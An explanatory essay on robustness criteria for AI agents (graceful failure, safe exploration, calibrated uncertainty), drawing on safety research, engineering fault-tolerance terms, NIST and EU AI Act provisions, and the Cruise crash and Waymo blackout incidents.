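# Graceful failure, safe exploration and calibrated uncertainty as criteria for AI robustness

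## An agent outside the conditions it was trained for

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working acceptably in circumstances its developers did not prepare it for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as one of three branches of AI safety and defines it as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Machine learning does not provide that guarantee by default, so researchers also ask for more specific properties, including graceful failure, safe exploration and calibrated uncertainty. A system fails gracefully if the harm stays limited, the failure is visible and recovery remains possible. It explores safely if it keeps the harm it causes while learning by trial and error within a stated limit. Its uncertainty is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

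### A robot changes buildings

Much of the theory concerns agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose a series of actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate how such systems cause accidents. In one example, the robot moves from factory floors to an office, where the harsh cleaning materials that worked well in the factory could do a lot of harm. The office might also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and would try to wash with soap.

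The standard model of a setting like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible.

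Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of moving the robot from the factory to the office. Every floor in the factory is concrete. Solvent removes a stain nine times in ten, and water three times in ten. Removing a stain adds 1 point, each attempt subtracts 0.1, and damaging a floor subtracts 20. Neither liquid damages concrete, so the penalty never applies in the factory. Solvent therefore scores 0.8 points per attempt on average and water 0.2, and the robot learns to use solvent. The office has carpet, which solvent ruins, so each attempt with solvent now scores 0.8 − 20 = −19.2 points on average. The robot keeps using it because nothing in its training connected the type of floor to the choice of liquid.

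This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the first distribution and p∗ for the second. They want a model to perform well often on p∗, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. The carpet robot does neither. Speech recognisers that some of these researchers had trained on clean recordings also failed in both ways. They did very poorly on noisy speech and were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

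Statisticians can correct for one mild kind of shift. Call the input x and the correct output y. If the mix of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not, so that p₀(y | x) = p∗(y | x), one can weight each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x) and use the old data to estimate how well the model will do in the new setting. Suppose that one factory patch in a thousand was carpet after all, and that half the patches in the office are. Each carpet example then counts 500 times, so the estimate depends heavily on a few patches. If the factory had no carpet, there would be no carpet examples to weight. One also cannot test the assumption that the correct outputs stay the same without knowing the correct outputs in the new setting. A sheet of paper on the floor is rubbish in a factory but may be a contract in an office, and the weighted estimate would not reveal that the correct output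 had changed.

Even a small change in its environment can make an agent fail. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of miniature tests on grids of at most ten cells by ten. In one test, the agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. After a million training steps, the experimenters shifted the bridge by one cell. A2C and Rainbow, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the day, averaged −78.5 and −72.5 points per episode on the new layout. In some runs the agent headed straight for the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The result is about narrow training, since these were small networks that had trained on only one layout. Leike and colleagues point out that practice on many layouts would have made the test an ordinary one.

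Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes similar failures outside the laboratory. Pneumonia detectors trained on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car hit a pedestrian in part because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

### Inputs that arise by chance and inputs that someone picks

The office cat is a novel input, one that is unlike the training data but occurs naturally. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses because it makes the system fail. Plaut's example is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a language model's trained refusals. Plaut counts this as a different type of distribution shift from the natural kind.

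The difference matters most when interpreting an error rate. Suppose the cleaning robot's policy goes badly wrong on one floor pattern in a million. The robot will meet such a pattern by chance about once in a million floors, but a vandal who finds one and prints it on a doormat can make the robot fail every time it comes in. Testing on typical floors gives a fair idea of the risk from chance but hardly any idea of the risk from vandals.

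A policy that works well when chance decides where the reward goes can fail when an opponent decides. In another of the gridworlds, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, chance decides which, and the agent does well by finding the box that holds the reward more often and sticking to it. In the red room, an opponent predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward in the other box. An agent that keeps choosing the same box there gets almost no reward, and the best it can do is choose at random. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until the random moves injected by its training procedure happened to carry it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule had cut the random moves to 1 per cent. A2C learned a policy that was itself random and did almost as well as possible.

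### Where the fault lies

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, in which case even perfect learning gives harmful results. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, as when a robot would have to ask people about every stray object before throwing it out. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns harmful behavior because it has too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for the job.

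"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes both safe exploration and robustness to distributional change as problems of learning. The two differ in why the agent takes the harmful action. A robot that is still learning to mop should experiment with different strokes, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot that used solvent on the carpet was following a policy that had long worked, rather than experimenting. A robot that keeps learning after the move could cause harm in both ways.

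Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a reward R and a performance function R∗, which scores what the designers actually want and which the agent never observes. They call a challenge a robustness problem if R and R∗ are identical and a specification problem if they differ. The carpet robot has a robustness problem because its reward included the penalty for damage from the start. Their robustness tests cover distribution shift, adversaries, safe exploration and self-modification, meaning actions that alter the agent's own program.

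AI Safety Gridworlds suggests that specification problems should probably come before robustness problems. A more robust agent collects more reward, so the pursuit of reward already pushes towards robustness, whereas an agent has no reason to correct a faulty reward function. The paper's island test shows how often an agent can fail before it learns. A robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, which breaks it, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. Both algorithms learned the route, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither could use the distance reading. These failures do no harm in a simulation that resets. But the pursuit of reward makes an agent more robust only if the agent survives its mistakes and can learn from them, which is much less safe to assume of a real robot.

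### Would more training remove the difficulty?

The vase, a stock example in this literature, has been used to illustrate both specification problems and distribution shift. In the version Leike and colleagues took from Amodei and colleagues, a robot has to move a box and a vase stands in the way. This is a specification problem because the reward covers only the box. In Plaut's example of distribution shift, a robot has learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients, and in use it finds a vase on the worktop. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three.

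Three reward functions might agree about every worktop in the training set and disagree only about vases. The data fit all three equally well, so more practice on the same sort of worktop does not favour any of them. Developers can add vases, but Plaut argues that they cannot add everything, because the world will keep producing situations that did not exist when training ended. Constant human supervision would catch some of the errors, but there are too few people and they react too slowly. An AI supervisor may also misjudge the new situation. Plaut concludes that agents should learn to detect unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. The argument does not cover accidents caused by faults that are also present in training but so rare that testers miss them.

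The same ambiguity has appeared in an actual agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent has to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95 per cent of the time. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping the gaps and avoiding the enemies. Going for the coin and going for the wall had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not favour one goal over the other.

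How far this generalises depends on a qualification in Plaut's statement, that the robot cannot tell *without additional information*. Such information is often available. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that an unbroken vase in a room people use is evidence that they want it unbroken. Their algorithm starts from the room as the robot finds it, the state s₀. For each candidate reward function θ, it computes p(s₀ | θ), the probability that a person acting on θ would have left the room in that state, summed over all the paths the person might have taken. It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable. Somebody who did not care about vases would quite likely have walked through this one, so the unbroken vase is evidence for a reward that penalises breakage. In a small simulated room, the robot went round the vase on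 its way to a door, although its instructions mentioned only the door.

The method failed when the vase stood well away from any route the person would have taken. Its survival then carried no information, and the robot broke it. A cruder rule that penalised any change to the room spared that vase, but it also penalised putting a fresh battery in a toy train. The simulations supplied the robot with a hand-coded list of features, including the number of broken vases. Without that feature, the robot would be in the same position as Plaut's at the start.

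Broad training is a stronger reply, because it can supply such concepts. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control wheeled robots with arms. Such robots doing housework supplied 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first training phase, and the rest came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. After training, the robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes not used in training. When the researchers raised the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the number of samples fixed, performance generally rose, and at 104 it was similar to that of a model trained in the test homes. Web data made no significant difference on the chores, but it helped a good deal when someone asked the robot to pick up a kind of object missing from its robot data. That is close to the vase case, though the robot only had to find the object a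 person named, not judge whether it would matter if the object broke.

In September 2026 the company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that it had not used for training. *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the robots fully completed 237 of 420 attempts at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, about 56 per cent. A Chinese news report, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* (华尔街见闻), adds that an otherwise identical model without the broad pretraining on human behaviour managed 9 per cent, and that both models had learned the three chores in other places. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose vision-language model direct a humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen, and the robot tidied up with no training specific to that room. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco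 company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service, a commercial version of the cleaning robot of 2016.

Training can therefore help with situations it did not include. A robot with general knowledge of households can guess that vases matter, and the guess will usually be good. Plaut's argument still holds in a narrower form. Some of the missing facts are local. Whether a particular chipped vase is an heirloom or rubbish depends on the household, and no amount of data from other homes will settle it. Better average performance also doesn't show how bad the remaining failures are. Black and colleagues list mostly harmless ones, such as trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, or opening and closing the same drawer several times. Figure's test gave no partial credit and counted any human safety intervention as a failure, so a badly placed pillow and a robot that somebody had to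 stop received the same mark. An adversary will also search for the cases in which the robot still fails.

The three criteria address these leftover cases, and they depend on one another. A fallback, which is what the agent does when it should not trust its normal action, is useful only if something triggers it, and the obvious trigger is the agent's own uncertainty. A robot that is as confident on carpet as on concrete will not stop to ask for help when the floor changes. Exploration needs the same uncertainty estimate to distinguish untried actions that are merely unpromising from those that could be ruinous, and the resulting experience can correct the robot's confidence in a new building. But confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar places, so the estimate will miss some errors, and the outcome then depends on whether people can notice and repair the failure.

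## What it means to fail gracefully

Most of the vocabulary for graceful failure comes from engineers, who have always had to plan for breakdowns they could not prevent. They distinguish a fault, such as a dead sensor or a corrupted number, from a failure, in which the system as a whole stops doing its job. Much of their work goes into keeping faults from becoming failures, and the rest into limiting the harm from failures that still happen.

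### The engineering vocabulary

A fault-tolerant system keeps providing the same service when a part fails. When the grid goes down, a building's backup generator supplies the same voltage, and the people inside may notice nothing. Some computers achieve this by voting. If four of five processors compute 5 and the other computes 6, the system uses 5 and takes the disagreeing processor out of service. With only two processors, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which processor has it.

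Voting protects against broken parts but is much less useful against a gap in training. Five copies of the cleaning robot's policy would all choose to use solvent on the office carpet, so voting would not catch the mistake.

When a system cannot hide a fault, its designers have to choose what it does instead. The usual terms for the options follow, though engineers do not always use them the same way.

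| Term | What the system does after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant | Keeps up full service | A generator takes over from the grid |
| Fail-operational | Keeps its essential function going | An aircraft stays controllable after one flight computer dies |
| Gracefully degrading | Carries on at a reduced level | A car that loses one of its two brake circuits keeps about half its braking power |
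| Fail-safe | Moves to a state that protects people | A lift's brakes clamp when the power goes |
| Fail-secure | Moves to a state that protects property or data | A vault stays locked in a power cut |
| Fail-silent | Stops producing output, so that errors do not spread | A faulty sensor drops off the network |
| Brittle | Works normally up to some limit, then collapses | A concrete beam with too much steel in it gives way without warning |

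One machine can combine fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour. Becker and Voss (2016), in *A Formal Model and Analysis of Feature Degradation in Fault-Tolerant Systems*, treat these as options that designers can mix across the elements of a system when some functions are more critical than others.

Fault tolerance also depends on a failure model, typically a limit on how many parts fail at once. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out that real systems sometimes exceed this limit, and they propose graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance when they do. A trained agent relies on a similar assumption, that the situations it meets will resemble its training data, and distribution shift violates it.

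### A weaker specification, written in advance

"Reduced service" is a vague term until someone specifies which reductions are acceptable. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) gave a formal way to do this. They assign a specification, which defines a program's correct behaviours, to each set of constraints the program might satisfy. The preferred specification applies when the program can satisfy all the constraints. If a change in the environment makes some of them impossible to meet, the specification for the remaining constraints applies, and it permits additional behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated".

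Let S(A) be the behaviours permitted under a set of constraints A. If A ⊆ B, then S(B) ⊆ S(A), so dropping constraints can only add permitted behaviours. The specifications form a lattice, an ordered structure with the strictest at one end and the most permissive at the other.

Suppose two cleaning robots share a list of jobs over a radio link. When everything works, they must take the jobs in order and do each job only once. If the link drops, neither robot can tell what the other has done, so they may duplicate jobs but must still keep to the order. If the link holds but the list loses its time stamps, they may change the order but must not duplicate jobs. If both failures occur, they may change the order and duplicate jobs. All four specifications forbid skipping a job, because the designers judged that leaving a spill in a corridor was dangerous, while mopping a floor twice was only a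 nuisance. With these specifications, anyone can check whether the robots behaved acceptably during a radio outage.

The drawback of the lattice is that somebody has to judge every combination of constraints. Two constraints give four specifications, and 20 give 2²⁰, a little over a million. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) described the lattice as current practice and sought a more scalable approach based on a system's architecture, in which component failures disable non-critical features but leave critical ones intact. *RELAX*, a language for writing software requirements, lets analysts mark which requirements may be relaxed in an emergency and specify the conditions the system must monitor.

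Recovery needs a specification too. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka note in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (2017) that after some faults a program cannot return to a state that satisfies all its original requirements, so it has to aim for a degraded specification. In *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024), Chu, Koe and colleagues use the same mechanism for degradation and recovery. Their system temporarily weakens a requirement when conditions are bad and strengthens it again once the environment returns to its expected range.

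These changes need a trigger, which makes the approach hard to apply to a trained agent. Herlihy and Wing's examples include site crashes, network partitions, attempts to read a value too soon after writing it, and security breaches, all of which a designer can describe beforehand. But nobody had written down "the floor is concrete" as a constraint on the cleaning robot. If somebody had, and had fitted a sensor for it, the method would have handled the office well. Without a list of such constraints, the agent has to work out for itself that a condition it relied on no longer holds.

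### Collapse at the boundary

David Woods, who studies how organisations and machines cope with surprises, starts from situations that nobody listed in advance. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past that boundary by drawing on new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Emergency departments do this when they change how they work to cope with the number of patients after a mass-casualty event.

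On this account, the quantity to watch is saturation, or how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. Suppose each of 50 cleaning robots asks a person for help when uncertain, on average once every five hours. That makes 10 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 20. If the fleet then moves into a carpeted building and the rate triples, the staff fall behind by 10 requests every hour. Asking for help can work when one robot is uncertain but fail here because all the robots encounter the same unfamiliar floor at once.

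Woods also argues that systems are generally more brittle than those responsible for them realise, partly because staff fill the gaps unnoticed. An automation project that removes those staff may therefore remove the system's reserve as well. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods reports having warned since 1987 that brittleness hampers autonomous systems, and complains that people have played the problem down on the grounds that the next advance in AI or control theory would fix it. The paper's counterexamples are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy supply. Neither was a failure of a learning system, so they are weak evidence about what better AI can do. Broad training has plainly widened the range of situations that household robots can handle. But Woods's more general point still holds, because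 a system with finite resources always has limits, and its developers may be wrong about where they are.

Graceful extensibility is too much to demand of every agent. A robot that stops at the edge of the carpet and calls someone has failed gracefully, even though it has not extended what it can do.

### Four conditions for an agent

These ideas suggest four conditions for an AI agent to fail gracefully: the harm stays within a stated limit, someone who can act on the failure can see it, recovery is possible, and performance declines in proportion to how unfamiliar the situation is. We can test whether each condition is needed by leaving it out.

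Without the limit on harm, a robot could leave a tap running above a server room in a very unusual building and still count as failing gracefully. An alarm would go off and the company could restore everything from backups within a month, but it might not survive that long without its servers.

Failures need to be visible mostly because the other protections stop working when nobody notices a problem. If a robot's detergent strips a little of the seal from a floor each night, the damage from any one night is trivial and resealing would fix it. But if nobody notices for a year, the floor is ruined. Visibility matters less for an error that corrects itself and does no further harm, although people who don't know about it would still trust the robot more than they should.

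A graceful failure must also be recoverable. Suppose a robot, on its first day in an office, throws away the only copy of a signed contract in full view of the staff. The immediate damage may be modest, but nobody can undo it or tell that day how much harm it will eventually cause. An agent can also damage itself irreversibly, like the gridworld robot that breaks when it enters the water.

The condition on proportion needs a more exact form. Let d(x) be the distance between a situation x and the nearest situation in the training data, and let L(x) be the agent's average loss in x, meaning the harm it does there. The condition is then

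L(x) ≤ ε + κ · d(x)

where ε is the loss one accepts on familiar ground and κ is the extra loss one accepts per unit of distance. The limit on harm adds a ceiling H that no single failure may exceed, however strange the situation. Take ε = 0.1, κ = 2 and H = 25, and put the office carpet at distance 1 from the factory's concrete. The bound allows an average loss of 2.1 on carpet. The robot with the solvent does damage of 20, which is under the ceiling but more than nine times what the bound allows.

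Slightly unfamiliar situations are common, so an agent that did the maximum tolerable damage in each of them would soon do a great deal. A gradual decline also gives warning, as when a beam bends and cracks before it breaks. But an abrupt loss of function can be intended, as when a circuit breaker cuts off the current at a threshold. The bound should therefore apply to harm, not usefulness, or it would rule out stopping abruptly when in doubt. If stopping itself does harm, as it can when a robotaxi halts in a traffic lane, that harm counts towards L(x).

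A single failure is enough to check the limit, visibility and recovery. Proportion describes the agent as a whole, because it compares failures at different distances. It therefore seems best to define a graceful failure by the first three and to treat proportion as a further demand on the agent.

The value of that demand depends on how distance is measured. Grey carpet may be very close to grey concrete in a camera image but far from it in how it reacts to solvent. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the failures can always satisfy the bound by declaring that the bad cases were far away. Fixing the measure beforehand makes the bound testable. The agents in the lava-bridge test, whose scores collapsed when the bridge moved by one cell, would violate it for any modest κ. Attackers look for such points, where a small change causes a large loss.

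### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose agents A and B each carry out 1,000 tasks. A makes 100 errors that each cause 1 unit of harm, and B makes one error that causes 100 units. Both average 0.1 units of harm per task. B is more accurate, with 99.9 per cent of tasks right against A's 90 per cent, but only A stays within a limit of 10 units of harm per failure.

Testing is also likely to miss B's error. If B fails at random once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 500 tasks has about a 61 per cent chance of producing no errors, and the developers would then estimate B's loss at zero. A's errors would appear in almost any trial, where people could study and correct them.

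If the numbers include everything that matters, the two agents are equally bad. The preference for A rests on doubts that they do. People know the harm from a familiar nuisance much better than the harm from a rare disaster, and losing 100 all at once can ruin somebody who could have absorbed 100 losses of 1 over a year. The same reasoning can count against A, because if its 100 errors share a cause and occur in 100 robots on the same morning, the owner loses 100 at once. Anyone setting a limit on harm therefore has to state whether it applies to one error, one robot or the whole fleet.

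A speech recogniser illustrates how graceful failure differs from accuracy, robustness and resilience. If it gets 99 per cent of words right in a quiet room, it is accurate there. If it still gets 99 per cent right in a noisy street, it is robust in the sense that it does not fail. If it drops to 60 per cent in the street and returns to 99 per cent indoors, it is resilient in the sense that it recovers. A reader cannot tell from these percentages which words from the street are wrong, or what anyone did in reliance on them.

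"Resilience" has other meanings. Slides on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), list four: rebound from a shock, robustness to well-modelled disruptions, graceful extensibility, and the ability to keep adapting over cycles of change. Only rebound overlaps much with the recovery condition, and an agent can rebound fully no matter how much harm it has done to others.

### Noisy speech, and a lock without power

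The confidently wrong speech recognisers that Amodei and colleagues described fail on visibility, however serious their errors are. Suppose two recognisers each get 60 of 100 words right in the street. One prints all 100 as if they were certain. The other flags 45 words as doubtful, including 35 of the 40 it got wrong. A typist who listens again to the flagged words can reduce the errors in the second transcript to 5, provided that the product has kept the recording.

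The harm from a speech recognition error depends on how the transcript is used. Writing "fifteen" instead of "fifty" is a minor flaw in the captions of a chat show but could be dangerous in a dictated prescription. A model that fails gracefully in one product may therefore not do so in another, so one cannot judge whether its failures are graceful without knowing its use.

An electric lock in a power cut is a harder case, because the conditions do not settle whether it should open. If it opens, people can escape a fire, but thieves can get in. If it stays shut, the stock is safe, but people may be trapped. Both failures can be obvious, and someone can usually fix either within an hour. The recovery condition gives some reason to prefer opening, since an owner can often replace stolen goods and nobody can reverse a death. That reason no longer holds if the door belongs to a laboratory that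 stores dangerous viruses. Designers can sometimes avoid the choice, for example with a mechanical push bar that opens the door from the inside while the lock holds on the outside, but otherwise someone has to rank the harms.

That someone is often the owner, who pays for the lock and would bear the cost of a theft, while the people behind the door risk being trapped. The same conflict can arise over an agent's fallback. A cleaning robot that freezes in a corridor whenever it is unsure protects the furniture and its owner's investment, but it may block someone in a wheelchair. Whether that counts as graceful depends on whose losses are included in L(x), a choice the definition can make explicit but cannot settle.

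### The requirement in official texts

In the United States, the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves most of that choice to the organisation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve. One of them, Measure 2.6, is that the system is shown to be safe, to carry no more remaining risk than the organisation tolerates, and to be able to "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Measure 2.6 also calls for safety metrics covering real-time monitoring and response times for failures, which come close to visibility and recovery. It has no counterpart to proportion and does not define a safe failure.

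Under a separate item, the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance. It should consult users and affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The lock's owner would therefore decide how much to consult the people behind the door. The framework is voluntary, and its wording may change, since version 1.0 is under revision according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) page.

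The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its wording on fail-safe behaviour is weaker because it permits fail-safe plans as one means of compliance and does not require them. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and listed uses such as remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

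*Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. That description would cover the robot that stops at the edge of the carpet, if somebody had set a boundary on floor types, but it fits badly where stopping is itself dangerous.

Article 15 also obliges providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how harmful the errors are. Agents A and B could truthfully declare 90 and 99.9 per cent accuracy. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The legislators named health, safety and fundamental rights as the interests to protect, so harm to the people behind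 the door counts under the Act, which NIST's framework does not guarantee.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason it gives is the delay in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only harmonised standard for high-risk systems to have appeared by then covered quality management, so providers still had none for robustness.

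The omnibus changed where Article 15 applies but not its wording. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may limit how the article applies to products whose own safety laws offer at least equivalent protection. Machinery, which can include industrial robots, no longer falls directly under Article 15. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the rules under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

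## What makes a fallback action safe

A robot that stops at the edge of an unfamiliar carpet and calls someone does well because stopping there does almost no harm. An agent in doubt usually has a harmless option like this in an office corridor, but it may not have one on a city street. Two failures of driverless taxis in San Francisco showed that either moving or stopping can be the wrong choice, since the first involved a car that should have stayed still and the second involved cars that should have moved.

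### A stable stop

Engineers of automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback the "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. It means a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that SAE puts safety outside the document's scope.

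The fallback with the least risk, in the ordinary sense, is the one with the smallest expected harm, and that harm depends on the state in which the agent takes the fallback. J3016, however, requires only that the car stop and stay stopped, so a car halted on a railway crossing meets the requirement just as one parked at the kerb does.

SAE's J3016 standard sorts automated driving into levels. A Level 4 car must manage its own fallback, while a Level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. He wants SAE to add a minimum requirement that a stop must meet to count as a fallback.

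### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She got past the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned, and recommends assuming that the investigation shows the company in the best possible light.

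| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane about 21 feet ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
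| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then started a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. This would have been reasonable after a light knock on the side, but with a person underneath, it was about the worst thing the car could do, and Koopman has no doubt it made her injuries much worse.

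The software misjudged the collision partly because the car's body hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The investigators identified no hardware or software fault, so a spare computer running the same program would have pulled over too.

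Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. Koopman also suggests that intense public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

The failure was not visible to everyone who needed to see it. The remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but Cruise's incident team at first logged a minor collision. A clear message that the car had dragged the woman reached the company's crisis channel more than six hours after the crash. A bystander called the emergency services.

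### San Francisco without traffic lights

Two years later, Waymo's driverless cars had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for an answer.

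In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

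The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Not all the stops were at dark signals, since ordinary congestion could also cause them. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026.

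The 96 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off would count towards it. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Still, the cars handled most dark signals well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published soon after the outage, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops were at dark signals, most crossings would have had none.

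Waymo and the city described the effect on emergency services differently. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a Waymo representative conceded a "small number of instances" of obstruction at a conference in January, but withheld the stoppage figures as trade secrets. Waymo published the figures three weeks later and said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

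*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency workers moved a car in at least four of them. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others hindered firefighters on their way to two fires. Dispatchers spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and were on hold for most of that time. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

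Three hindered emergency responses may well be a "small number", so the two accounts can both be true. The city's figures also include the staff time spent on the stalled cars, on an evening when emergency calls were already about 40 per cent above average. The city acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

The 5 pm surge does not fully explain two details in the city's records. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge. Reports also peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the streets still had to leave.

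### When every car asks at once

The cars overwhelmed the people who answered their requests for help, as the cleaning robots did when they all met carpet at once. An example with invented numbers shows how much of a fleet this can stop. Suppose 800 cars share a team that can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once every 160 minutes of driving, so the team receives 5 requests a minute and is idle half the time. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 10 requests arrive in only about one minute in 70, and the team soon catches up.

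Then the lights go out, and each car sends a request once in every 40 minutes of driving, four times as often as before. Twenty requests now arrive each minute and the team answers 10, so the queue at first grows by 10 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the growth slows, and it stops when 400 cars are waiting. The 400 still driving then send 10 requests a minute, as many as the team can answer. By then half the fleet is standing still, and each car waits 40 minutes for its answer.

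With 200 cars and the same team, the same blackout would produce 5 requests a minute and hardly any queue. A company with a small fleet could go through several blackouts and conclude that its fallback works. Similarly, Waymo says it set up its confirmation checks during early deployment, found them effective in smaller outages, and later began refining them to match its current scale. In the invented case, a team that grew in step with the fleet would have coped, so the useful measure is staff per car during the hour when the most cars need help at once. Waymo did not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at the March hearing.

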